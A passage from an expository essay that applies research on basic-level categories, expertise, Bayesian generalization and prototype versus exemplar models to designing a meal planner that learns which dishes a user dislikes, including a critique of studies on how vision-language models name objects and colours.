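A computer would need a formula to find the basic level among categories that nobody has named, and "informative and distinctive" is too vague to serve as one. Rosch and colleagues proposed using cue validity, which is the probability P(c|f) that a thing belongs to category c given that it has feature f. Wings are a good cue for birds because most things with wings are birds. The researchers added up the cue validities of a category's features and expected the total to be highest at the basic level.

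Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, recount an objection that Murphy raised in 1982. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird. If cue validity is a true probability, the broadest category will therefore always score at least as high as any narrower category within it. Rosch and colleagues had already granted this point in a footnote, but replied that their measure was not a probability because it ignored how common each category was. They didn't give an exact formula for the measure. Using the reverse probability, P(f|c), which psychologists call category validity, doesn't help because it tends to favour the narrowest category. For example, "robin" is a better guide than "bird" to whether something can fly.

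Corter and Gluck instead asked how much better someone can guess a thing's features after learning its category. They assumed that people guess a feature about as often as it occurs, which is roughly what people do in experiments on learning probabilities. If a proportion P(f) of things have the feature, a person guesses it with probability P(f) and correctly guesses that it is present with probability P(f) × P(f). Once they know that the thing belongs to c, that rises or falls to P(f|c)². They learn this only when the thing does belong to c, which happens with probability P(c). The usefulness of the category, or category utility, is therefore

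CU(c) = P(c) Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

A feature that everything has adds nothing to the sum. In Corter and Gluck's example, all newspapers use black ink, so the word "tabloid" doesn't help anyone predict the ink's color.

Suppose a room contains eight pieces of furniture: two kitchen chairs, two living-room chairs, two floor lamps and two desk lamps. The chairs share three features (a seat, a back and room for a person), and the lamps share three others. Each of the four subkinds also has one feature of its own, such as a cushion for the living-room chairs, which makes ten features in total.

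For "chair", P(c) is 1/2. The probability of each of the three chair features rises from 1/2 to 1, adding 0.75, and that of each of the three lamp features falls from 1/2 to 0, subtracting 0.25. The features of the two chair subkinds rise from 1/4 to 1/2, adding 0.1875 each, and those of the two lamp subkinds fall from 1/4 to 0, subtracting 0.0625 each. The sum is 2.25 − 0.75 + 0.375 − 0.125 = 1.75, and multiplying by P(c) gives 0.875. For "kitchen chair" the sum is larger, at 2.25, but P(c) is only 1/4, so the result is 0.5625. For "furniture" the result is 0, because everything in the room is furniture and the word doesn't change the probability of any feature.

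The next table compares the three measures, with the two kinds of validity calculated only from features that members of a category have.

| Category | Total cue validity | Average category validity | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Chair | 5 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Kitchen chair | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.5625 |

The made-up room only illustrates the formula. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, tested it on data from Hoffmann and Ziessler, who had taught people three hierarchies of invented categories. People were fastest with the top level of one hierarchy, the middle level of another and the bottom level of the third. Cue validity was highest at the top level in all three, and so was the product of cue validity and category validity. Category validity alone did not distinguish the levels. A version of category utility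 that also counts what people learn when a thing is *not* in the category correctly ranked the levels of every hierarchy by how fast people were. The simpler version given above did the same except for one tie. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) develops the idea further, proposing that people learn the categories that share the most information with the features of what they experience.

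"Chair" wins only because the formula scores one category at a time. The two kinds in the room have a combined utility of 2 × 0.875 = 1.75, while the four subkinds together have 4 × 0.5625 = 2.25. Someone who always knows the exact subkind can guess more features than someone who knows only the kind. Gluck and Corter compared levels by their average utility per category, which in effect penalizes each extra category. That makes sense for people. Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* describes the purpose of a category system as giving the most information for the least mental effort. A computer can keep thousands of categories with little memory or computation, so the formula gives no reason for a meal planner to stop at "fish" in its own records. It can store tuna, salmon and every other ingredient, and still say "fish" when it talks to people.

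Category utility also depends on which other objects are present. If someone removes the lamps from the room, the utility of "chair" drops to 0 and that of "kitchen chair" becomes 0.25. Similarly, asking "Do you like fish?" is useful when someone is choosing from a mixed menu but useless in a restaurant that serves only fish.

### How the level moves with expertise

One of the students in the 1976 experiments had been an airplane mechanic. He listed far more attributes for kinds of airplane than the other students, and pictured airplanes from underneath, focusing on the engines. Rosch and colleagues suggested that experts might have a more specific basic level, but they had only this one case.

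In *Object Categories and Expertise* (1991), Tanaka and Taylor tested the suggestion on 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices in the other's subject. Outside their own subject, the experts gave basic-level names to 76% of the pictures, much like Rosch's students. Within it, they used subordinate names such as "robin" or "beagle" 57% of the time. They also listed almost as many new features for the narrow categories as for "bird" or "dog", and recognised a robin as a robin about as quickly as they recognised it as a bird.

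The furniture example suggests why experts' narrow categories might become about as useful as the basic ones without clearly surpassing them. If each subkind had three features of its own, as each kind does, instead of one, the utility of "chair" would be 1.125 and that of "kitchen chair" 0.9375. The two would be equal only if each subkind had six features of its own. The numbers come from an invented room, but they fit Tanaka and Taylor's interpretation that expertise makes the subordinate level easier to reach without creating a second basic level. They reasoned that even to a breeder, "dog" remains the broadest category whose members look alike. A designer doesn't need to resolve that dispute, since on either view an expert may find "fish" too general.

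How specifically people name things also depends on what they do with their knowledge. The birdwatchers used subordinate names for 74% of the birds, while the dog experts used them for only 40% of the dogs. According to Tanaka and Taylor, this is because birdwatching consists largely of telling species apart, whereas dog experts mostly handle, train and breed one or two breeds. Tanaka (2005) cites a 1997 study by Kathy Johnson and Carolyn Mervis as further evidence that experts prefer to identify things below the basic level.

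Expertise can be very narrow. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that a collie owner may say "collie" for that breed and "dog" for every other. They did not test this, but if they are right, most users of a meal planner will be experts about something. A user who grew up eating mackerel may distinguish three ways of curing it and call everything else "fish". No single level in the taxonomy would suit this user, and assigning each person an "expert" or "novice" setting would be wrong for many people. A simpler approach would be to adopt the narrower words a user already uses and keep everyday words for the rest.

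### Whether AI models use the same names

A planner that recognises food from photographs might use a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. Such models learn from text that people wrote, so they might give basic-level names without special training. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested two small open models on 50 images from each of 565 categories. Each model was asked to describe the main subject "in minimal words", and an answer counted as basic-level if it contained the category's name. Llama 3.2 used the name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%.

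Sawyer and colleagues count anything above 50% as a human-like preference for the basic level, reasoning that the basic level is by definition the one people use most often. But with three levels to choose from, the most common level could account for little more than a third of the answers, so the definition doesn't imply a 50% threshold. The threshold is also far below the 98.6% that Rosch's students reached, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because those students named clear pictures of single objects. Sawyer and colleagues didn't give people the same photographs and instructions, so we don't know whether people would have scored around 60%, which Llama matches, or around 95%, which would make the models' answers quite unlike theirs.

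The scoring both overcounts and undercounts basic-level answers. It counts "kitchen chair" as basic-level because the answer contains "chair". If a model mistakes a chair for a stool or uses a synonym, the scoring counts it as having avoided the basic level, because the researchers treat every miss as a broader or narrower name. Their category names came from an image collection whose makers chose common, concrete words, and none of the 1976 tests of attributes or shape confirmed that each word is basic.

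They also told the models to name the kind of expert who would know about the object, claim to be one, and then describe the object. Basic-level names fell to 54% of Llama's answers and 49% of Molmo's. The drop is too large to be chance, although the published counts give a test statistic of about 14 for Llama, not the 77 reported in the paper. It is much smaller than the drop in people. Tanaka and Taylor's experts used basic-level names for 76% of pictures outside their subject and 43% within it. Expertise may not explain the models' whole drop, because they had at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an answer and used some of them to introduce themselves, which left less room for the description.

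*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) later tested how models name colours. The models agree well with people on typical colours but much less on the rest, so agreement on clear cases doesn't guarantee agreement on unclear ones. Studies of people find 11 basic colour terms, but the models settled on 21. Models differed in how finely they divided the same range of colours, with some using only core terms and others adding words for lightness. A model could also give the same colour different names on different objects.

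Sawyer's two models date from 2024, and neither result is much evidence about the far stronger models available in late 2026. A designer could settle the question for a particular product in an afternoon by having the model and a few dozen prospective users name the same pictures of food. If the model uses "yellowfin" where users say "tuna", telling it to use everyday words may be enough. If not, the designer could retrain a vision model on human judgments.

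### Which words to use in a question

Basic-level words are a good default for questions to users because almost everyone knows them and quickly recognises what they refer to. They also avoid the ambiguity of broader words such as "animal". This follows fairly directly from the experiments, although the participants were naming and checking pictures rather than answering questions about what they like.

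People may name things at the basic level without holding their preferences there. The basic level predicts many features moderately well, but what a person wants may depend on one feature, which may belong to any level. Category utility doesn't account for this, because its formula gives every feature the same weight. Suppose a shopper in the furnished room cares only about cushions. If we count only that feature, the utility of "living-room chair" is 0.23 and that of "chair" is 0.09, so the narrower category becomes more useful. A vegetarian diner may care only about whether a dish contains flesh, and the category that best predicts this is broader than "fish".

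A planner can still find such preferences with basic-level words if it asks about more than one category. Of the three users who refused the tuna salad, one objects to tuna, one to fish and one to all animal dishes. If the planner asks whether they avoid fish and they answer literally, the first says no and the other two say yes. A planner that took "yes" to mean only fish would offer chicken curry to the user who avoids all animal dishes. If it also asks about chicken, it can tell all three apart without using the word "animal". But this only works when the objection follows the taxonomy. A diner who avoids farmed fish, or anything that makes the kitchen smell, might say yes to fish and no to chicken, and the planner would wrongly stop offering them wild salmon or a cold prawn salad.

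## Choosing how far a preference should extend

A planner can't ask about every dish, so it has to guess which ones a refusal covers. Psychologists have studied a similar guess by telling people a new fact about one kind of plant or animal and asking what else the fact holds for. People extended such facts less far than you would expect from how they name things.

### People say "tree" but draw conclusions about oaks

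*Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997) starts from a conflict between two findings. The anthropologist Brent Berlin and his colleagues had found that people in small societies living close to nature sort plants and animals mainly at the level of "oak" and "robin", which Atran and colleagues call the generic species. In Rosch's tests, the basic level for American students was one level higher, at "tree", "bird" and "fish". Neither group of researchers had studied how people use these categories to draw conclusions.

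Atran and colleagues compared five ranks of category, such as plant, tree, oak, red oak and common red oak. Each question stated that all members of one category had some unfamiliar property, then asked whether all, some or none of the members of a broader category had it too. For example, if all red oaks have a certain protein, do all trees have it? Pairing each rank with every rank above it gives ten kinds of question. Twenty-one people who had grown up in Michigan, aged 17 to 25, answered 56 questions each. Six men and six women aged 50 to 80, all Itzaj Maya from a village in the Guatemalan rainforest, each answered 53 in their own language, about invented diseases of local species such as the black vulture. Until recently, Itzaj men farmed, hunted and tended the forest, while the women mainly ran the household. If familiarity with nature decided how far people generalize, the Itzaj should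 have stopped at a narrower category than the Michigan participants did.

Both groups were about as willing to generalize from red oak to oak as from common red oak to red oak, and much less willing to generalize from oak to tree. The researchers scored each answer from 1 for "none" to 3 for "all", and calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on the level of the broader category.

| Boundary | Itzaj | Michigan |
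|---|---|---|
| Between "plant" and "tree" | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Between "tree" and "oak" | 37.2% | 19.5% |
| Between "oak" and "red oak" | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Experience made some difference. The students trusted conclusions about all trees or all birds a little more than the Itzaj did, and the Itzaj drew an extra distinction among the kinds of tree they tend. These effects were small next to the drop in trust above "oak". *Does rank have its privilege* (Coley, Medin and Atran, 1997) reported a similar comparison that included 15 Itzaj aged 54 to 80. It tested only steps from one rank to the next, and the drop came at the same point for the Itzaj and American students.

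The students' answers are surprising because they knew so little about the species. In a separate experiment, students could identify most local birds only as "bird". So an American might look at an oak, call it a tree, and still expect a protein to be shared by oaks but not by trees in general. Atran and colleagues think this is because people everywhere presume that each generic species, even one they would not recognise, has an essence, an inner nature that produces its typical look and behaviour.

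A more mundane explanation is that the names suggested the answer. "Red oak" contains the word "oak", but "oak" doesn't contain the word "tree". The researchers had chosen the American categories mainly by the form of their names, and one choice was mistaken because the northern meadowlark is not a lark, though the students probably didn't know that. Atran and colleagues accept that names can tell people which categories to generalize over, but argue that names can't explain why people expect members of a named category to share hidden biological properties. That seems right, but an effect of names would matter to a designer whatever its cause. A menu that lists "yellowfin tuna" may encourage users to think of tuna as a group in a way that "yellowfin" would not.

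Fish were a partial exception in both groups. The students extended a property of a narrow kind, such as rainbow trout, to all fish in 39% of answers, but to all animals in only 4%. They still generalized more readily to "trout". The Itzaj put their main boundary above "fish" instead of above "catfish". Atran and colleagues suspect that this is because the Itzaj believe water spreads disease, and the questions were about diseases. If so, how far people generalize depends on the property as well as the taxonomy, and they may generalize a dislike very differently from a disease.

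### From proteins to preferences

None of these participants had to judge how far anyone's likes or dislikes extend. People may generalize about proteins only as far as "oak" because of what they believe about biology. Someone who dislikes a food because of its texture, its smell or the way it was caught has no reason to stop at the same level. An allergy is closer to what the experiments tested, but the planner needs to know which foods are actually dangerous to the user, and people's intuitions about proteins are a poor way to find out.

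The studies give a designer another reason not to infer the extent of an objection from the word a user chooses. They also suggest that a designer could mistakenly measure users' knowledge instead of their expectations. *Knowledge, expectations, and inductive reasoning within conceptual hierarchies* (2004) separates what people know about a category from how much they expect its members to have in common, and examines how each relates to the conclusions people draw. Its participants, who were five-year-olds, eight-year-olds and adults, listed features of living things and artifacts. Such lists, like those Rosch collected, record knowledge, but a person who knows almost nothing about oaks can still firmly expect them all to be alike inside. To find out how far a user expects a refusal to reach, a designer has to ask about new cases, because a list of what the user associates with "fish" won't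 contain the answer.

### Learning a word from a few examples

Children face a version of the tuna problem whenever they learn a noun. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" can't tell whether the word means Dalmatian, dog or animal. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, proposed that learners weigh these nested hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) P(h)

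Here h is a hypothesis about what the word covers and X is the set of examples. The likelihood, P(X | h), comes from assuming that each example is a random draw from the things the word covers. If the word covers K things, any particular one has a probability of 1/K, and n independent examples have

P(X | h) = (1 / size of h)ⁿ

provided that all of them fall under h. If any does not, the likelihood is 0. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. It favours the smallest category that contains all the examples, and it does so more strongly with each new example. Three Dalmatians are consistent with "dog", but if "fep" meant dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence that no other breed had turned up.

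The prior, P(h), has to limit the effect of this principle. If every set of objects were equally plausible in advance, the best hypothesis would always be "exactly the examples so far", and the learner would never apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum allowed only categories that formed clusters in people's similarity ratings, and gave more weight to the more distinct clusters. In one version of the model, they also multiplied the prior of each basic-level category by ten. Finally, the model averages over its hypotheses, so the probability that "fep" applies to a terrier is the total probability of every hypothesis that includes both terriers and the examples.

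They tested this on 22 students at MIT and Stanford, who helped a puppet called Mr. Frog find the other "feps" among 24 photographs. Each student saw animals, vegetables and vehicles, and the percentages below are averages over all three, with animals as the example. After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", students chose 96% of the other Dalmatians, 76% of the other dogs and 9% of the other animals. After seeing three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of the other dogs. They chose 91% of the other dogs after seeing three dogs of different breeds, and 87% of the other animals after seeing three different animals.

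Children aged three and a half to five did much the same in a later experiment, accepting 40% of basic-level matches after one example and 6% after three narrow ones. Children who saw one object heard its name three times, while those who saw three objects heard the name once for each, so only the number of objects could explain the difference. A planner should probably also count distinct examples rather than repetitions. If a user turns down the same tuna salad on three Mondays, the planner has one example of a dish they dislike and good evidence that they meant it.

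The tenfold bonus for basic-level categories raised the model's correlation with the adults' choices from 0.89 to 0.99, but slightly lowered its correlation with the children's, from 0.91 to 0.89. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people acquire the bias toward basic-level categories as they learn how others use words. They say it reflects beliefs about how people use nouns, not about which concepts are more natural. A designer therefore has no reason to copy it into a prior over preferences. People say "fish" far more often than "tuna", but that doesn't make an objection to tuna more likely to cover all fish. It would be better to base the prior on how many past users who refused tuna also refused salmon, and how many refused chicken as well.

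The model predicts that children who know more categories should generalize more narrowly from several similar examples, but Jenkins et al. (2015) found that they generalized more broadly. This counts against the model as a full account of how children develop, but less against its use for adult users.

### When the examples arrive one at a time

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) doubted that the effect came from reasoning about coincidences. When three Dalmatians appear side by side, people can compare them directly, which draws attention to the spots and white coat they share. That alone might make people generalize narrowly. With the pictures side by side, 19 adults behaved as before, choosing 48% of basic-level matches after one example and 11% after three. The researchers then showed another 20 adults the three examples one after another, for a second each. The effect reversed, and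 these adults chose 31% of basic-level matches after one example and 53% after three. In a further experiment, people still didn't become more conservative with six examples.

This would be a serious objection for a meal planner, since users' complaints arrive days or weeks apart. But Spencer and colleagues also changed the order of the questions. In their study, the adults who saw examples one at a time had answered the three-example questions first, whereas Xu and Tenenbaum's adults had started with single examples.

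In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each, separately varying timing (whether people saw three examples together or in sequence) and order (whether the one-example or three-example questions came first). They reproduced both earlier results when they copied each method exactly, and found that order explained the conflict. When the one-example questions came first, people generalized far more narrowly from three examples than from one, by 1.10 to 1.43 standard deviations, whether they saw the three together or in sequence. When the three-example questions came first, the difference was close to zero with the examples together and somewhat reversed, by 0.18 to 0.43 standard deviations, with the examples in sequence.

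Lewis and Frank think that people who had already seen three Dalmatians treated the lone Dalmatian as a fourth. That explains why the difference disappears, but less clearly why it reverses, and they call their suggestion about the reversal highly speculative. The earlier examples still affected people's answers when the new question used a different made-up word.

In these experiments, examples shown "one at a time" appeared a second or two apart, much closer together than complaints spread over a month. But a planner keeps a log, so it can avoid the difficulty people have in comparing things they saw weeks ago. The dispute matters to a designer mainly as evidence about what people expect. If people read three similar examples as pointing to a narrow category, then a user who gives three similar examples probably expects the planner to do the same. The experiments tested only how people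 learn words, so this is an inference about how they would want a system to learn from them.

### What three tuna refusals are worth

Suppose 64 dishes on a menu contain animal flesh. Sixteen of these contain fish, and four of the sixteen contain tuna. The planner has learned that the user dislikes tuna, and it has three hypotheses about how far the dislike extends. Let the priors be 0.2 for tuna alone, 0.5 for all fish and 0.3 for all animal flesh. These priors are illustrative, and a real planner would estimate them from other users' data.

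Now the user opens the app and, unprompted, names a tuna dish they never want to see again. If they picked it at random from everything they object to, the probability of naming that dish is 1/4 under the tuna hypothesis, 1/16 under the fish hypothesis and 1/64 under the animal hypothesis. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.05, 0.031 and 0.0047, and dividing each by their total gives posterior probabilities of 0.58, 0.36 and 0.05. If the user names three tuna dishes, the likelihoods are the cubes of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, and the posterior probability of the tuna hypothesis rises to 0.96.

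| Evidence | Tuna only | Fish | All animal dishes | Objects to salmon | Objects to chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| User names one tuna dish | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| User names three tuna dishes | 0.96 | 0.04 | under 0.001 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |

The last two columns add up the probabilities of the hypotheses that cover each dish, as Xu and Tenenbaum's model does. After the first complaint, "tuna only" is the most likely hypothesis, so a planner that kept only its best guess would serve salmon despite a 42% chance that the user objects to it.

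If the user's three complaints are about tuna, salmon and cod, "tuna only" is impossible and the probability of "fish" rises to 99%. The animal hypothesis still fits, but someone who objects to all meat would be unlikely to name fish all three times.

The same reasoning works when the hypotheses aren't nested. Suppose the three tuna dishes were also cold, and that the menu has 20 cold dishes. Both "tuna" and "served cold" fit, but the likelihood is (20/4)³, or 125, times higher under "tuna". Xu and Tenenbaum use similar reasoning to explain how people decide whether a new word names a shape or a material. In an experiment by Sandeep Prasada and colleagues, people who saw one irregular lump of an unfamiliar substance preferred to call it "some blicket", as though the word named the substance. When they saw several lumps with the same irregular shape, they preferred "a blicket", because the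 matching shapes would be a strange coincidence if the word named only the substance.

The calculation assumes that the user is equally likely to name any dish they object to, which is rarely true because people complain about what they have recently eaten. Suppose three out of every four fish dishes at the user's canteen are tuna. Someone who hates all fish would then complain mostly about tuna. Three tuna complaints would multiply the odds that the user dislikes only tuna, rather than all fish, by (4/3)³, or about 2.4, instead of by 64. With the same priors, those odds would be roughly even instead of about 26 to 1. A planner that uses the size principle should therefore weight each dish by how often the user comes across it.

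### When the system picks the dishes

With the two salads, by contrast, the planner chose what to offer, so further refusals of tuna gave no information about salmon. The size principle relies on the extra information in the user's choice of examples, so it doesn't apply when the user didn't choose them.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people notice this difference in a separate study with drawings of made-up objects. In one condition, an experimenter who knew the word pointed out three very similar "feps". In the other, the experimenter pointed out one and asked the learner to find two more, with a sticker for a child who got both right. Learners cautiously picked objects that looked like the first, so both groups had much the same three examples. Learners who got all three examples from the experimenter then applied the word narrowly, while those who had picked two themselves applied it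 more broadly. A learner who doesn't know the word can't be drawing at random from the things it covers, so the similarity of the examples they pick isn't evidence that the word has a narrow meaning.

The original study was small, with 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank repeated it five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. All five results were in the same direction, but only two were statistically reliable. Pooling them with the original data gave an effect size of 0.53, about a third of the 1.49 first reported for adults. The largest replication, which recruited 500 people, had an effect size of 0.71. People seem to take account of who chose the examples, but less consistently than the first study suggested.

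A planner should be consistent, because it knows which dishes it offered. If it offered three tuna dishes and the user refused all three, the refusals are equally probable under every hypothesis, so the priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 don't change. There is still an 80% chance that the user objects to salmon. A planner that applied the size principle to its own offers would put that chance at 4%, because it would treat its habit of offering tuna as evidence about the user. Each further tuna dish it offered would increase the error.

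Many apps mix the two kinds of evidence. A user who scrolls through a full menu and removes three dishes has chosen those examples, and leaving the other dishes in place may be evidence that they don't mind them. If the app instead suggests a single dish and the user taps "no", the app has chosen the example. The designer should record what else was on the screen at each refusal, since a list of refused dishes doesn't include this.

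Acceptances are more useful than further refusals of the same kind. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, one object that is *not* a "fep" rules out every hypothesis that includes it, however the learner came across it. Real diners are less consistent, and under the choice model used for the salads, a user who avoids fish still picks salmon over beans 12% of the time, compared with 50% for a user who minds only tuna. If the planner starts from the priors and the user picks the salmon, the probability of "tuna only" rises from 20% to 51%. Three refusals of tuna offered by the planner would have left it at 20%.

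### Asking one level up or down

After a refusal, the designer can have the planner assume a narrow objection, assume a broad one, or ask. The choice between the first two depends on how bad each mistake would be. After one complaint that the user volunteered, there is a 42% chance that salmon is unwelcome, so serving it makes sense if serving an unwelcome dish is less than about 1.4 times as bad as leaving out a welcome one. After the user refuses dishes that the planner chose, the chance is 80%, and serving salmon makes sense only if serving an unwelcome dish is less than a quarter as bad as leaving out a welcome one.

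Asking a yes-or-no question is worth the interruption when the planner estimates that both answers are about equally likely, because the answer is then most informative. The same rule determines how general the question should be. After one volunteered complaint about tuna, the planner estimates a 42% chance that a user who answers literally will say yes to "Do you avoid fish?" and only a 5% chance of a yes to "Do you avoid chicken?" It should therefore ask about fish, one level up from the complaint. After three volunteered complaints about different tuna dishes, the chance of a yes to the fish question falls to 4%, so the planner doesn't need to ask.

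When the planner chose the dishes, it expects an 80% chance of a yes about fish and a 30% chance of a yes about chicken. Chicken is closer to an even split, so if the planner can ask only one question, it should go up another level and ask about chicken. After the same three refusals of tuna, the planner may therefore need to ask nothing or to ask about chicken, depending on who picked the tuna.

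When the user names a category, a narrower question is more useful, because "I don't like fish" may only be about last night's tuna. The planner can ask whether the user would also avoid salmon. It should ask this more readily when the remark follows a particular meal than when the user is filling in a profile, where "fish" is more likely to mean all fish.

For matters of taste, the planner can also test a guess by offering the dish. Including salmon among several options does little harm, and the user's choice is as good a sign of what they want as anything they say. But if the objection might be an allergy, the planner must ask before putting salmon on the menu.

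## Choosing between prototypes, exemplars and rules

The planner has to judge each new dish from the ones the user has already accepted or refused. It could compare the new dish with an average of the dishes the user liked, store every dish and look for close matches, or apply a rule such as "no raw fish". Psychologists have argued for half a century about which of these people do when they learn a category, and they have written formulas precise enough for an engineer to use.

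### Why some members are better examples than others

Many philosophers and psychologists used to assume that every category has a definition, a list of features that all its members share. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the things a word refers to might instead resemble each other as relatives do. One might have features A and B, another B and C, and a third C and D, with no feature common to all three.

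Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested this idea by having 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six broad categories. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. For fruit, the shared attribute was "you eat it". The researchers then gave each thing a family-resemblance score. An attribute that 15 of the 20 vehicles have adds 15 points to the score of each of those vehicles, and a vehicle's score is its total. These scores closely matched other people's ratings of how good an example each thing was, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis thought this explains why people feel sure that a category has a common core, since the examples that come to mind first do share many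 attributes.

Being a typical member is different from being a favourite. The raters were told that someone might prefer to own a Pekinese and still think a retriever is a more typical dog. So a planner can't work out what a user likes from how typical a dish is, but it can use typicality to guess what the user's words cover. Someone who writes "no fish" almost certainly means to exclude salmon, but they may not have been thinking of squid, or of Worcestershire sauce, which usually contains anchovies, so it is worth asking about those.

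Typicality ratings also don't show how people store a category, because at least two quite different mechanisms would produce the same ratings. Rosch separated the ratings from claims about what the mind stores or processes, and thought there was little evidence for such claims.

### The prototype and exemplar formulas

Both models start by measuring how far apart two items are and turning the distance into a similarity:

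d(x, y) = Σ wₖ |xₖ − yₖ|

s(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y))

Here xₖ is the value of item x on feature k. The attention weight wₖ sets how much feature k counts, and the weights add up to 1. The sensitivity c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. At a distance of 5, similarity is 0.007 if c is 1 and 0.61 if c is 0.1.

If p₁ is the average liked dish and p₂ the average disliked dish, the prototype model gives

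P(liked) = s(x, p₁) / [s(x, p₁) + s(x, p₂)]

The exemplar model replaces the averages with sums over the dishes on file:

P(liked) = Σ_liked s(x, y) / [Σ_liked s(x, y) + Σ_disliked s(x, y)]

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the first version of this, the context model, in 1978. Its features either match or don't, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by a factor below 1. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986 extended it to features that vary by degree, using the formulas above. Because mismatches multiply, one close match can outweigh several loose ones. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, a remembered dish that differs in one feature contributes 0.2, while four dishes that each differ in two features contribute 0.16 in total. In four experiments by Medin and Schaffer, the context model predicted learning, responses to new items and response speed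 better than a rival model that weighed each feature independently.

The exemplar model can also explain why people find the central item of a category highly typical even when they have never seen it. Suppose a category has six members, each differing from an unseen central item in a different feature, and that each mismatch halves the similarity. The central item's total similarity to the members is 6 × 0.5 = 3. Each member's total is 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25, where the 1 is its similarity to itself. Nosofsky and Johansen explain that the prototype benefits from redundancy because it resembles many stored items, whereas a stored item may closely resemble only itself.

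Researchers disagree about whether this effect is large enough. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda reported that in one well-known task, people favoured the centre more strongly than exemplar models predict. Zaki (2007) found strong evidence that people in this task were still learning during the test, which calls for another explanation of the same data.

### A diner who likes tuna raw or well done

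The two models can disagree completely. Suppose a user likes tuna raw or pan-cooked for 10 minutes, but sends it back at 5 minutes, when it is half done, and at 15, when it is dry. The planner is considering a new recipe with tuna cooked for 5 minutes. Cooking time is the only feature, and c is 1.

The average liked dish has 5 minutes of cooking and the average disliked dish has 10. The new recipe sits exactly on the first average and 5 minutes from the second, so the prototype model gives

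P(liked) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) = 99%

For the exemplar model, the two liked dishes are each 5 minutes away, while one disliked dish matches exactly and the other is 10 minutes away:

P(liked) = 2e⁻⁵ / (2e⁻⁵ + 1 + e⁻¹⁰) = 1%

The table applies both formulas to the four dishes the user has already judged.

| Minutes in the pan | User's verdict | Prototype model: P(liked) | Exemplar model: P(liked) |
|---|---|---|---|
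| 0 | Liked | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | Disliked | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | Liked | 1% | 99% |
| 15 | Disliked | 1% | 1% |

The prototype model gets half of the cases wrong because the average of raw and well done is half done, which this user dislikes. The exemplar model's success depends on its sensitivity, c, which a designer also has to estimate from data. With c at 0.1, the model gives the new recipe a 47% chance, which is little better than a guess.

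People may at first make the prototype model's mistake of treating every category as if it had one centre. Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986), in *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, taught people categories whose members clustered around either one centre or several. People learned the single-centre categories faster, and early in training they responded to the others as if they also had one centre. A cook who had seen only a few of this user's plates might well make the same mistake and serve the tuna half done.

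### How people change as they learn

In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) tracked people throughout learning, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tested them only at the end. Students sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words, such as "gafuzi", into two groups of seven, and a computer signaled whether each answer was right or wrong. In one version of the task, each group contained an exception, a word that shared five of its six letters with the other group's prototype.

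The researchers fitted both models to each student's answers at successive stages. When the groups included exceptions, the prototype model had a lower error than the exemplar model over the first 168 trials (0.47 against 0.56) but a much higher one over the last 168 of 560 (0.65 against 0.30). For more than 200 trials, students put the exceptions in the wrong group about as reliably as they put ordinary words in the right one, although the buzzer corrected them every time. None of 3,000 randomly chosen settings of the exemplar model reproduced this stage.

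The result was different when each category had only four words and the categories were harder to tell apart. The prototype model never had an advantage, and by the end its error was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the exemplar model. Drawings of bugs produced the same difference between large and small categories. Smith and Minda suspected that exemplar models had done so well in earlier work because most experiments repeated the same few items, which made the items easy to memorise. They preferred a mixed account, in which people compare items with a prototype, guess, or recall a memorised item, and gradually come to rely mainly on memory.

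Even the shift towards exemplars may depend on how often things recur. In most laboratory tasks, an item is equally likely to return however long ago it last appeared, but in newspaper headlines, email and parents' speech, a word becomes less likely to return the longer it has been absent. Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, ran the nonsense-word task both ways, with 60 people in each condition. They reproduced the shift towards exemplars on the usual schedule. When each word appeared often at first and then less and less, the exemplar model's advantage shrank over time instead of growing.

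Restaurant dishes are more like the headlines, since a special is on the menu for only a few weeks. If the result carries over to food, a user may come to judge past dishes by a general impression, while the planner still gives full weight to last spring's verdict. A designer could give old verdicts less weight, but stable tastes would then take more effort to relearn.

### The case for exemplars

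In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (2020), Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar ran a test that should have favoured prototypes. They taught people ten types of igneous rock using nine photographs of each type, then tested them immediately and again a week later. The 58 people who completed both tests saw the old photographs, ordinary new rocks, and near copies of the old photographs, which the researchers made by rotating, recropping and slightly lightening or darkening them.

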